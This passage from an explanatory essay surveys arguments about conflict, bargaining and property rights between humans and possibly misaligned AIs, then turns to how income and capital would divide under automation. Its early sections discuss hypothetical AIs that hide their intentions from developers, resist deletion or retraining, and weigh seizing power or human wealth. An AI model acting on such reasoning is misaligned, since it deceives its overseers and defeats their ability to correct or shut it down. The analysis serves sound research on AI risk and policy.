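Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with this specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger than its maker, so it would take its maker's resources and use them to gain more power rather than make paperclips. A clever paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It could still use specialists in research, because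 they have no power to seize anything. Gans concludes that the AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, and so couldn't make people worse off.

Gans raises two objections to his own argument. First, the AI might be better than people at giving its helpers the right goals, for example by building a specialist that hands over everything it seizes. He doubts this would be easy, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and might keep gathering power just in case. Second, the AI might improve itself without creating a separate agent, and he concedes that the original danger would then return. Thompson assumes a harder case, in which the AI can control its helpers.

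Human behaviour is another reason for doubt. People face this same control problem, and AI companies keep building stronger systems anyway, partly because each expects its competitors to. An AI with rivals might take the same risk. It might not need the specialist if people had already put it in charge of weapons or factories. Gans's argument is a good reason to think AIs will be wary of one another, but that wariness may not keep them weak.

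### Bargaining before a fight

Some people expect a misaligned AI to prefer a settlement. The general argument is that fighting destroys things both sides want. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicts that unaligned AIs will seek legal rights, get jobs and trade within existing institutions rather than overthrow them.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025). He uses a standard model of war in which two sides fight over a pot of resources, the fighting destroys part of it, and the winner gets the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each would get an average of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original pot, from fighting. Both would be better off with any split that gave each of them more than 40%.

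The deal can fail if the AI and people disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its own chances at 60%, while people put theirs at 70%. The AI wants at least 48% of the pot and people want at least 56%, which adds up to 104%, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought an AI before, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

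A second difficulty is that the AI would probably keep getting stronger. People would know that it could demand better terms later, so they might attack while they could still win, and the AI might attack first because it expected them to. Some compromises would make this worse by weakening one side in the next dispute, as when people let the AI improve itself or the AI lets people keep an off-switch. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disagreements about strength often explain long wars poorly, and puts more weight on the fact that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain.

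Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says models like his don't apply to AIs dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. If an AI has a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the pot, it can expect to get 98.9% of the pot by fighting, so it would concede at most 1.1%. Eight billion people would need about 4% of the world's land even if they lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, so a 1.1% share of the land would be too little.

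*Agenda*, a post about trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes a case with the same 99.9% chance but a much larger prize. The AI offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe in return for not resisting. That would be far more than they need, if their share included the Earth and the AI kept its word once it was too strong to stop.

The post is more convincing about weaker AIs. Suppose an AI believes it has a 20% chance of taking over. At present its best option is probably to hide its intentions and make the attempt, because its developers would delete it if it confessed. If they offered it a deal instead, it might accept a fifth of the resources, or less if they could show that its real chance was only 5%. Good security would therefore reduce the share developers had to offer, as well as making an attack less likely to succeed.

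*Agenda* proposes that each side send an AI delegate into a sealed environment to negotiate, and that the two sides destroy the environment once the delegates reach a result. Trust funds could hold the AI's share, and developers could publicly promise never to use a fake negotiation as a trap. But no single company can promise the resources of a whole civilisation, and paying AIs not to attack might encourage them to invent threats.

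All these deals depend on how much damage people could still do. In the example with R = 50, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 250 more by taking everything than by taxing. To change its decision, people would have to be able to destroy two and a half times as much as the AI could seize at the start. They might be able to do that while the AI still relied on a few chip factories and power plants, but not once it had machines all over the world. So they would have to make the deal early and find a way to enforce it after they could no longer threaten that much damage.

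## Whether shared property law could keep the peace

A deal between people and AIs needs enforcement, which people usually leave to the courts. But no court today would hear a claim from an AI, because the law treats an AI as software that belongs to its maker. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this makes violent conflict more likely. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who modelled a war between humans and AI over resources.

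Salib and Goldstein would let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their belongings. This would make AIs, in a limited sense, legal persons, which are anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies have long been legal persons, although nobody thinks they have feelings. Salib and Goldstein likewise consider only how an AI would behave, not whether it is conscious.

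### The conflict that present law encourages

Suppose an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals. The owner would rather have one that shares 80%, and the law lets the owner delete the old one. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will help the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. Fines would not deter it, since it already expects to lose everything.

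Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs":

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 rather than 3,000, and attacking a hostile one brings 1,000 rather than 0. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

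The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If a surprise attack brought just 2,500, neither side would want to break the peace first. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Like Goldstein's model of war, the game covers only AIs that are roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be deleted would be enough to keep the peace. Owners could still make the AIs work for human goals. In their example, humans then get 3,500 and obedient AIs get 1,500, which is better for the AIs than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. But suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, which leaves them with 2,999. They would do better to leave the AIs alone and get 3,000, but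 then the AIs would attack. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share.

### Many small trades instead of one fight

Trade can make both sides better off, so neither has to sacrifice anything to keep it going. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to hear the case after a successful attack. But a court could enforce a contract in which humans supply some computing power and an AI designs a vaccine. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related argument that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive people.

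In Salib and Goldstein's game, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

They leave out discounting, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If d is the AI's discount factor from one trade to the next, trading forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, 3,583 trades are enough. At 0.9993, even an endless series is worth only about 4,290, so the AI attacks. If the two sides trade once a day, the threshold is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80. An AI that could double its industry every year would have a yearly factor of about 0.5, far below the threshold.

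Even very patient AIs might attack out of fear, because an AI that trades while humans attack gets nothing. If p is the chance that humans will trade and V is the value of all future trade, then trading is worth Vp to the AI and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). If V is 5,001, the AI should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that humans will. If V is 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. So trade has to be worth much more than a surprise attack.

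Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would show they were serious by giving up labour they could have had for nothing. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their prediction that people would override AI rights after a frightening incident, which they make to reassure readers who fear the rights would be irreversible. An AI could make the same prediction, and one incident involving another AI might then be enough to make it strike first.

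They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each side could remain useful to the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy fails if AIs no longer want anything from humans, for example because human workers use up energy that the AIs need. A superintelligence with robots could well reach that point.

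### A system that AIs need for themselves

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property because they need secure property among themselves. This argument doesn't rely on human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the AI company where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work.

He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's private and state-owned wealth, worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that people everywhere else would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. He expects AIs to reason the same way about humans, even if humans do no work and live entirely on rents and dividends.

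His historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry, requisitioned crops and tried to abolish money. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. A civil war was going on at the time, so the policy wasn't the only cause. The Bolsheviks' failure is good evidence that an economy needs secure property. But they threatened almost everyone who owned anything, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a government seizes one group's property and reassures the rest.

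A simple calculation, which isn't Assadi's, shows when AIs would gain by taking human wealth. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and taking the humans' share would cause enough distrust to destroy a share c of all wealth. The AIs start with 1 − h and end with 1 − c, so they gain whenever c is smaller than h. If humans own 10%, the AIs lose by taking it only if the distrust destroys more than 10% of all wealth.

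That could happen if there are several AIs of similar power, none of them knows which will be strongest later, and none can be confident that only humans will have their property taken. A single ruling AI has no partners whose trust it could lose. An AI that is sure it will always be the strongest needn't fear becoming a victim, and if everyone can see that only humans are at risk, c may be close to zero.

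Assadi thinks one AI is unlikely to quickly outgrow all the others. He uses Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's measure of how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, AI research by AIs can speed itself up explosively, and if it is below one, progress fizzles out. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that recent AI is above one. But an explosion would be too fast for anyone to build many more chips, so he lowers his estimate to 5–10%. METR's much later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't amount to an explosion, but it makes his figure look rather low.

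Continued progress makes it uncertain who will be strong later. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that AIs could stop respecting the property of humans, who produce nothing, and still respect the property of every AI that does useful work. Assadi replies that today's useful AIs will own property too by the time they become obsolete, so if they help establish a rule that useless owners lose their property, they will eventually lose their own.

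Filan then imagines a group of AIs that will never be obsolete and do 60% of all work. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate, because the AIs doing the other 40% might strike or demand higher wages. But the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres first. This might work, but it relies on the threat of force, and humans would need a similar threat of their own.

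### Whether AIs could leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book. They aren't sure there will be several comparable AIs. One might win outright, or several might merge their minds or build a joint successor that represents all their goals. In any of these cases, the AIs would no longer need property law to settle disputes among themselves.

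They also think separate AIs could keep a property system that excludes humans. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he will steal from you. In the same way, one AI could rob humans without alarming the others. The AIs might not have to judge one another by past behaviour, since they could inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be easier to trust. Humans couldn't take part in deals that rely on this, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

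Assadi doubts that this would be easy. AIs are neural networks, which are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that several parties build to enforce a treaty might contain a back door. He concedes that AIs will probably be better than people at making agreements, but he expects them to still judge one another partly by past behavior. If so, an AI that broke an agreement with humans could damage its reputation with other AIs.

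He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although Amazon can make far more complicated arrangements than he can. But a state stronger than Amazon protects the seller. Humans would have similar protection only if some court or alliance stronger than any single AI took their side, and whether AIs would set one up is in dispute.

The reply about the hen is the most damaging. A rule against robbing any AI is as easy to state as a rule against robbing anyone, and an AI could usually tell whether an owner was human. It could be harder for AIs to single out humans if humans owed them money and owned shares in the same companies, because AIs couldn't then ruin humans without hurting one another. Alliances that included both humans and AIs might also make it harder. Assadi fears that denying AIs rights would instead unite them against humans by giving them all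 the same grievance. He cites the Haitian revolution, which began as a slave revolt and after which the country's new ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. Nobody could say when or how the humans would take over, but it would be very surprising if they didn't. The comparison is a little unfair, since mice can't understand or enforce a contract, but it is still a good reason to doubt that AIs would forever accept laws under which humans owned nearly everything.

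### Pensioners, pigs and the Cherokees

Pensioners show that people can keep their property without working or being able to defend it. Younger workers could easily outvote or overpower them, but most expect to be old one day and want the same treatment. Assadi uses the comparison cautiously, because people also have special feelings about the old. Pensioners have children who love them, and in democracies they vote. An AI has no such ties to humans and will never become human. It could become obsolete, which is the nearest thing to old age, but it might expect other AIs to treat an obsolete AI differently from a human.

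Rentiers, who live off what they own, are a closer comparison because fewer people feel protective of them. Many have kept their fortunes for generations under stable laws. But a government can ruin them without seizing anything. After the inflation of 1923, German savers still owned their government bonds, but the bonds were worth almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies hold property in countries where they can't vote, and that few governments tax them into ruin, because that would end the gains from doing business with them. Humans who produced nothing wouldn't have that protection if AIs controlled taxes and money.

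Animals have done much worse. Assadi says this is because they can't understand a trade and don't respect one another's lives or belongings, so there is no shared system for humans to break. Filan answers that a pig can want not to be killed, and that the fear of AIs one day treating humans the same way doesn't lead humans to spare pigs. Assadi says that most people have never considered this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan replies that most people who work on AI risk, and so have considered it, still aren't vegetarians. This is only an impression, but it suggests that the fear of later being treated the same way has little influence when the victims seem different enough.

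Conquerors have often left people some property. British India's rulers let some princes keep their estates, and Aztec royals became Spanish nobles. Assadi thinks the colonisation of Tasmania is the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the conquerors. British settlers killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century, and most of the survivors died after the authorities moved them to a small island. He attributes the outcome to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system or leaders who could negotiate.

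The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a similar system of government. The United States took their land anyway in the 1830s and forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made later wars worse. That may be true, but Georgia gave much of the Cherokees' land to its white citizens by lottery, and those citizens went on buying and selling land among themselves because they could see that theirs would not be taken next.

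These cases suggest that people respect the property of owners who can't defend themselves when they expect to end up in the same position. A shared legal system helps if it creates that expectation, but the Cherokees' treaties didn't. Assadi himself estimates a 5–10% risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. It seems plausible that property rights would lower the risk in a world where many AIs develop gradually among humans, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

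### What peace might cost

AIs that can own property may come to own most of it. When a reader of the LessWrong post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether they would soon own all of it, the reply was that this depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. The reply also mentioned cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards work whose productivity grows slowly. Manufacturing's share of the economy shrank in the twentieth century as factories became more efficient, and AI might similarly increase the share that goes to human services, though this would help only people who still have work to sell.

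Assadi expects AIs to control most property more or less whatever people do, because he thinks they will earn more than humans and invest the money. If AIs started with 1% of all wealth, and theirs grew by 20% a year while humans' grew by 5%, AIs would overtake humans after about 34 years. After 60 years, humans would own about 3% of everything, although they would be nearly 19 times as rich as when they started. People who owned no land could still be in trouble if AIs had bid up its price.

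By the earlier calculation, this also changes how safe people are. At first, when humans own 99% of all wealth, AIs that could seize it would gain even if half of all wealth were destroyed in the process, so people would have to rely on their own strength. When humans own 3%, AIs would lose by seizing it if that destroyed even 4% of all wealth. Shared property law therefore protects people best once they own a small part of the world, but by then they may have little say in how AIs run the rest.

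Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report their activities to regulators. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret. AIs that broke the rules would usually lose money or the right to trade. That penalty could work well while AIs needed human courts and customers, but it would matter much less to AIs that could trade with one another under their own rules.

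Humans would also get less in the meantime, because a company that pays for an AI's training would no longer automatically own what the AI earns. Filan has asked whether the idea is secretly a proposal to pause AI, since companies might stop building AIs that keep their own wages. Assadi expects companies to train AIs that want to hand over the money, which would give the companies another reason to solve alignment. Filan replies that a company able to do that could probably make its AI safe without giving it property rights. Assadi answers that later generations of AI may drift away from what their makers intended. He would also accept a rule that gave the company a share of the AI's earnings.

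Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* is more optimistic, arguing that AI workers could speed up the economy as much as a new Industrial Revolution and that property and contract rights for AIs would provide a basis for better economic outcomes. Humans could then be far richer with a small share of the economy than they are now with all of today's. They could try to keep a larger share by taxing AIs, but the tax would reduce what AIs gain from peace. In Salib and Goldstein's game, if future trade is worth 10,000 to the AIs and humans tax half of it, the AIs keep 5,000, the same amount they could get from a surprise attack.

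## How income divides if AI does the work and people keep control

Suppose people keep control of AI, so that courts enforce property rights and governments can still collect taxes. Even then, AI could take over the work that most people live on. The income from that work would then go to whoever owned whatever was still scarce.

Growiec and colleagues work out what those things would be by dividing production into physical action and thinking. Physical capital, K, does the acting. It includes buildings and ordinary equipment as well as computer chips and robots. Thinking, S, comes from human minds, H, or from AI software, AI. Total output, Y, depends on both:

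Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI).

Machines and thinking are complements because moving 50 tonnes of earth takes both a digger and a decision about where to dig. In this model, when one becomes more plentiful relative to the other, its price falls so much that its owners get a smaller share of income. If the two were substitutes, the price would fall proportionally less than the quantity rose, so the owners' share would grow.

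The paper uses these functions as an example:

Y = (αK<sup>θ</sup> + (1 − α)S<sup>θ</sup>)<sup>1/θ</sup>

S = (βH<sup>ω</sup> + (1 − β)AI<sup>ω</sup>)<sup>1/ω</sup>

Here α and β are weights, and the exponents θ and ω show how easily one input can replace the other. A negative exponent means the inputs are complements, and one between 0 and 1 means they are substitutes. Machines and thinking are always complements, so θ is negative. The exponent for people and AI, ω, changes as AI improves.

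If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, then

income from AI software ÷ wages = ((1 − β) ÷ β) × (AI ÷ H)<sup>ω</sup>.

Suppose β is ½ and AI thinking becomes 100 times as plentiful as human thinking. The software's owners then earn a hundredth of what workers earn if ω is −1, and ten times what workers earn if ω is ½.

### From tool to replacement

As long as AI is only a tool, ω is negative. Software may earn a lot at first, but as it gets cheaper, the people using it become the scarce input. Software's share of income shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to workers and the owners of physical capital, much as it did before AI.

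If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, workers move into the tasks that still need them. Output grows much more than it would if AI were only a tool. But nothing gets finished without the human tasks, so spending shifts towards them, and software's share again ends up near zero. Many workers could still do badly during the transition. Workers whose entire job can be done by AI would earn no more than it costs to run the AI, while those doing tasks it can't do would probably get large raises.

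Once AI can do every essential task, ω is positive and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Growiec and colleagues expect most of what workers lose to go to the owners of chips and robots rather than to software companies. A company can copy a program onto a million more chips for almost nothing, but somebody has to build the chips, so hardware remains the scarce complement to software and its owners get the income.

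The table below puts illustrative numbers into their equations, with α, β and ω all set to ½, θ set to −1, and human thinking held at one unit throughout.

| Machines | AI software | Output | Machines' share | Software's share | Workers' share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 23% | 7% | 70% | 70 |
| 2 | 4 | 456 | 53% | 31% | 16% | 72 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,240 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 73 |
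| 100 | 10,000 | 41,400 | 96% | 4% | 0.04% | 15 |

Software's share of income rises and then falls, as Growiec and colleagues predict. They add that the size of this temporary rise depends on how many existing machines AI can operate. Total wages hardly change for a long time and then collapse, even though output has grown more than 400-fold, because workers are competing with almost free AI for the use of scarce machines.

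These results depend on software growing faster than hardware. If the last row had 10,000 machines instead of 100, total wages would be about 6,900 and software would get 79% of income, although workers' share would still be under 1%. Growiec and colleagues assume that machines and thinking eventually grow at the same rate. Taken literally, that would give software a constant share, so their conclusion that machines get everything holds only if thinking keeps growing faster than machines. This seems likely, since copying software is much easier than building machines. But a company with a large lead in AI could keep its software scarce by charging a high price, and the model leaves out that kind of market power.

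### What it means for one person

Someone with average earning power and a tenth of the average person's capital has 64% of the average income if labour gets 60% of all income (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64). She has 19% if labour gets 10%, and 10% if labour gets nothing.

She could still get richer. Suppose the average income starts at 100, so that she has 64. If AI raises the average to 1,000 while labour's share falls to 10%, she has 190. If labour's share falls to zero, she has 100. With labour's share at zero, she is better off than before as long as the average income grows more than 6.4-fold, but someone who owns nothing has no income, however much the economy grows.

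Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become extremely unequal. In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the extra tools would remove this check on inequality.

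The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorer half own 1%.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as labour's share of income fell to zero. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and cheap houses in places like Kansas City would be of little use in an automated economy. They suggest 0.95, though this is closer to a guess than an estimate. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

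After that, differences in saving could keep widening the gaps in wealth. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and capital returns 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests half, so their wealth grows by 18% and 10% a year. After 50 years the first is 33 times as rich as the second. With a 5% return, the first would be less than three times as rich. The rich can also invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into, and these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

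Poor countries would have a similar problem. For the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by bringing modern equipment to workers who had little of it. If machines can run without workers, a country with many people and little capital would lose that advantage.

### How far labour's share could fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, capital would have to keep earning enough to satisfy savers and make up for obsolescence, no matter how much capital there already was. New chips lower the value of old ones, and if AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, it has to earn 33%. Albrecht thinks returns could fall below such a threshold while capital's share was still 70% or 80%.

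The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Chips lose value quickly because new ones do more for the same money, so the amount of useful computing can keep growing even while owners write off old equipment. Even a capital share of 80% would be bad for most people. Someone with average wages and a tenth of the average capital would have 28% of the average income.

A different objection is that people will keep paying for work done by other people. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to shift to a "relational sector", such as teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft, where human involvement is part of what customers want. He compares this to the shift away from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, and people spent the money they saved on other things. In one of his experiments, people bid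 for art prints. Telling them that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but only 21% if AI had been involved.

Trammell takes up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and begins by showing how strong it is. Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human service is

10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>).

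Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction, and human service at most one. Yet if everyone has one unit of human service, its share of spending rises from 9% when each person has one unit of machine-made goods (K = 1) to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have nearly all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, so another one is worth almost nothing, while another unit of human service is worth as much as before.

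Trammell still expects labour's share to shrink towards zero, because companies keep inventing new goods that compete for people's spending. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, although no other company can sell it. Human services also take up customers' time, so a concert competes with whatever AI can offer that evening. Richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but labour's share of US income has fallen in recent decades even as the country grew richer.

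Imas claims that labour's share of income will remain substantial, but not that it will hold steady. His evidence makes it plausible that human services will employ many people for a long time, but it gives less reason to expect the income to be spread evenly. If most income comes from capital and few people own any, the relational sector could consist largely of work for the rich.

Another critic of Trammell and Patel, the blogger thezvi, isn't much bothered by the inequality. In *Dos Capital*, he says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. If the average income grew 100-fold, a 1% tax, shared equally, would give everyone as much as the average person has today. This is a good answer to worries about poverty, but thezvi concedes that people have reason to fear great wealth because its owners can turn it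 into political power.

### Giving people cash or capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways to share the income by how much control of the capital they give people. From least to most, these are:

- Philanthropy: the owners give money away, and nobody can make them continue.
- Universal basic income (UBI): the state pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the companies only by voting for governments that tax and regulate them.
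- A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares, votes as a shareholder and pays out the dividends.
- Universal basic capital (UBC): each citizen owns shares, votes them and receives the dividends directly.
- UBC with kill switches: each citizen can also shut down, or even destroy, some of the machines.

Trammell and Ho include kill switches, which they admit may sound cartoonish, because workers can now withhold their labour by striking, and people whose labour was worthless would need something else to withhold. But pensioners can't strike either, and they still get paid, so cash payments could be more stable than pessimists expect.

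People could also use a UBI to buy shares for themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might hand out capital anyway: many people would save too little, widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few overly powerful owners, and a large fund can make investments that small savers can't.

Redistributing cash can produce the same incomes as redistributing capital. Suppose the average income is 100 and labour gets 10% of all income. Someone with an average wage and a tenth of the average capital then has an income of 19. If the state taxes capital income at 50% and divides the proceeds equally, she gets 10 in wages, 45 from the state and 4.5 from her own capital, a total of 59.5. She gets the same total if the state instead spreads half of all capital equally and leaves the rest where it is. If labour still gets 60% of all income, either policy would raise her income from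 64 to 82.

If the average income grew to 4,500, a universal basic income of 45 would be only 1% of it. A government would have to keep raising the payment, and the owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against each increase. Dividends from universal basic capital would rise without a vote, but the law would have to stop people from selling their shares, or a few owners would soon hold them again.

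### What to tax

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in each of their cases. They assume the state divides the revenue from every tax equally among everyone.

| Policy | While people still do some essential work | Once AI can do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | The effect depends on which tax pays for it | Has to come mainly from capital, and rise with it |
| UBC | Reduces inequality in both ownership and income | Largely determines who gets what |
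| Tax on capital, chips or robots | Reduces inequality in income but not in ownership | Same, but now reaches nearly all income |
| Tax on AI use | Can help for as long as software earns a lot | Has little effect, because software's share is small |
| Tax on consumption | Helps, but less than a tax aimed at capital | Helps less than a capital tax, and misses whatever AIs use for purposes other than human consumption |

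A tax on AI use is often called a token tax, after the small pieces of text that language models process. It could at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. In the illustrative table above, a 50% tax on software's income would raise 16% of output when software's share of output was 31%, but only 2% when it was 4%.

That 2% would still be about 770, nearly eight times the whole economy's initial output. Growiec and colleagues rank policies by their effect on inequality, and the token tax fails by that standard. But a government that only wanted to keep everyone comfortable could still do a lot with the tax.

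An advantage of taxing land is that nobody can move it or produce less of it in response. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and a tax on them can't raise more than they earn. In a much richer world, such a tax could fund a decent minimum for everyone, but it would barely reduce the largest fortunes.

Albrecht argues that a capital tax could hurt workers. If savers want 4% a year after tax and capital earns little more than that, a 50% tax makes them save less, until capital is scarce enough to earn 8% before tax. Workers then have fewer machines, and their wages fall. Making the tax worldwide wouldn't prevent this, because people could still avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

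This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. It is less serious in the economy Trammell and Patel describe, where returns stay high however much capital there is. If capital earns 20% and the state takes half, savers still get 10%, so they keep investing, though more slowly. Suppose growth is the after-tax return minus 4 percentage points. The tax cuts growth from 16% to 6% a year. If labour gets nothing, the person with a tenth of the average capital is better off with the tax for about 19 years and worse off after that. Someone with no capital is always better off with the tax, because without it she would have nothing.

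Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does today. They note that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would avoid this in an economy that runs on capital alone, because it doesn't penalise saving. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, so they still prefer to tax capital, especially large inheritances.

### Public funds for AI wealth

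OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, an option between cash and personal ownership. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the proceeds would go directly to citizens. In Trammell and Ho's terms, this is a sovereign wealth fund unless citizens also get voting shares.

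OpenAI doesn't settle where the money would come from. Futurism quotes OpenAI's suggestion that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to "seed the fund". It objects that the plan would tie the public's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and possibly on automated labour. Those taxes could pay for the fund, but it would then take years to build up.

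If Growiec and colleagues are right, a fund that held only software companies would own a shrinking share of the economy, so it would do better to include chip factories, data centres and robot makers. This broader mix would also partly answer Futurism's objection, though the whole sector could still lose value at once.

The American senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Alaska already pays each resident about that much from its oil and mining fund, according to Prospect. The AI fund would have to be about 20 times as valuable to pay $20,000 a year.

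Smaller stakes would pay very little. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving the US government 5% of the company. If every company in Sanders's plan gave up 5% instead of half, the same dividend would be about $100 a person. For now, a public stake of either size would therefore be more like insurance than income. It would pay little if AI companies did poorly, but it could pay a great deal if they took over most of the economy, when people would need the money.

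### Capital that can leave

A government can tax only the capital it can reach, and owners can escape a tax by letting a factory wear out and building its replacement in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who puts all new investment into one after the other raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade, but at 100% this takes no more than a year.

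Automation would also make it easier for owners to move production to avoid taxes, because a factory that needs no workers can operate in an empty desert, in international waters or eventually in space. Countries could agree on a common tax and punish those that undercut it, as the United States forced Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy in 2010. But a tax haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and could threaten them militarily.

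Universal basic capital is less exposed to this, because shareholders still own their part of a company after it moves. The difficulty is getting the shares, since owners who see the transfer coming might leave first. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, which it can't move without losing its customers. Another proposal would have governments cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. Owners would have to pay before they had anything to move, but all the countries that can make chips would have to agree to the cap.

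### When AIs own capital too

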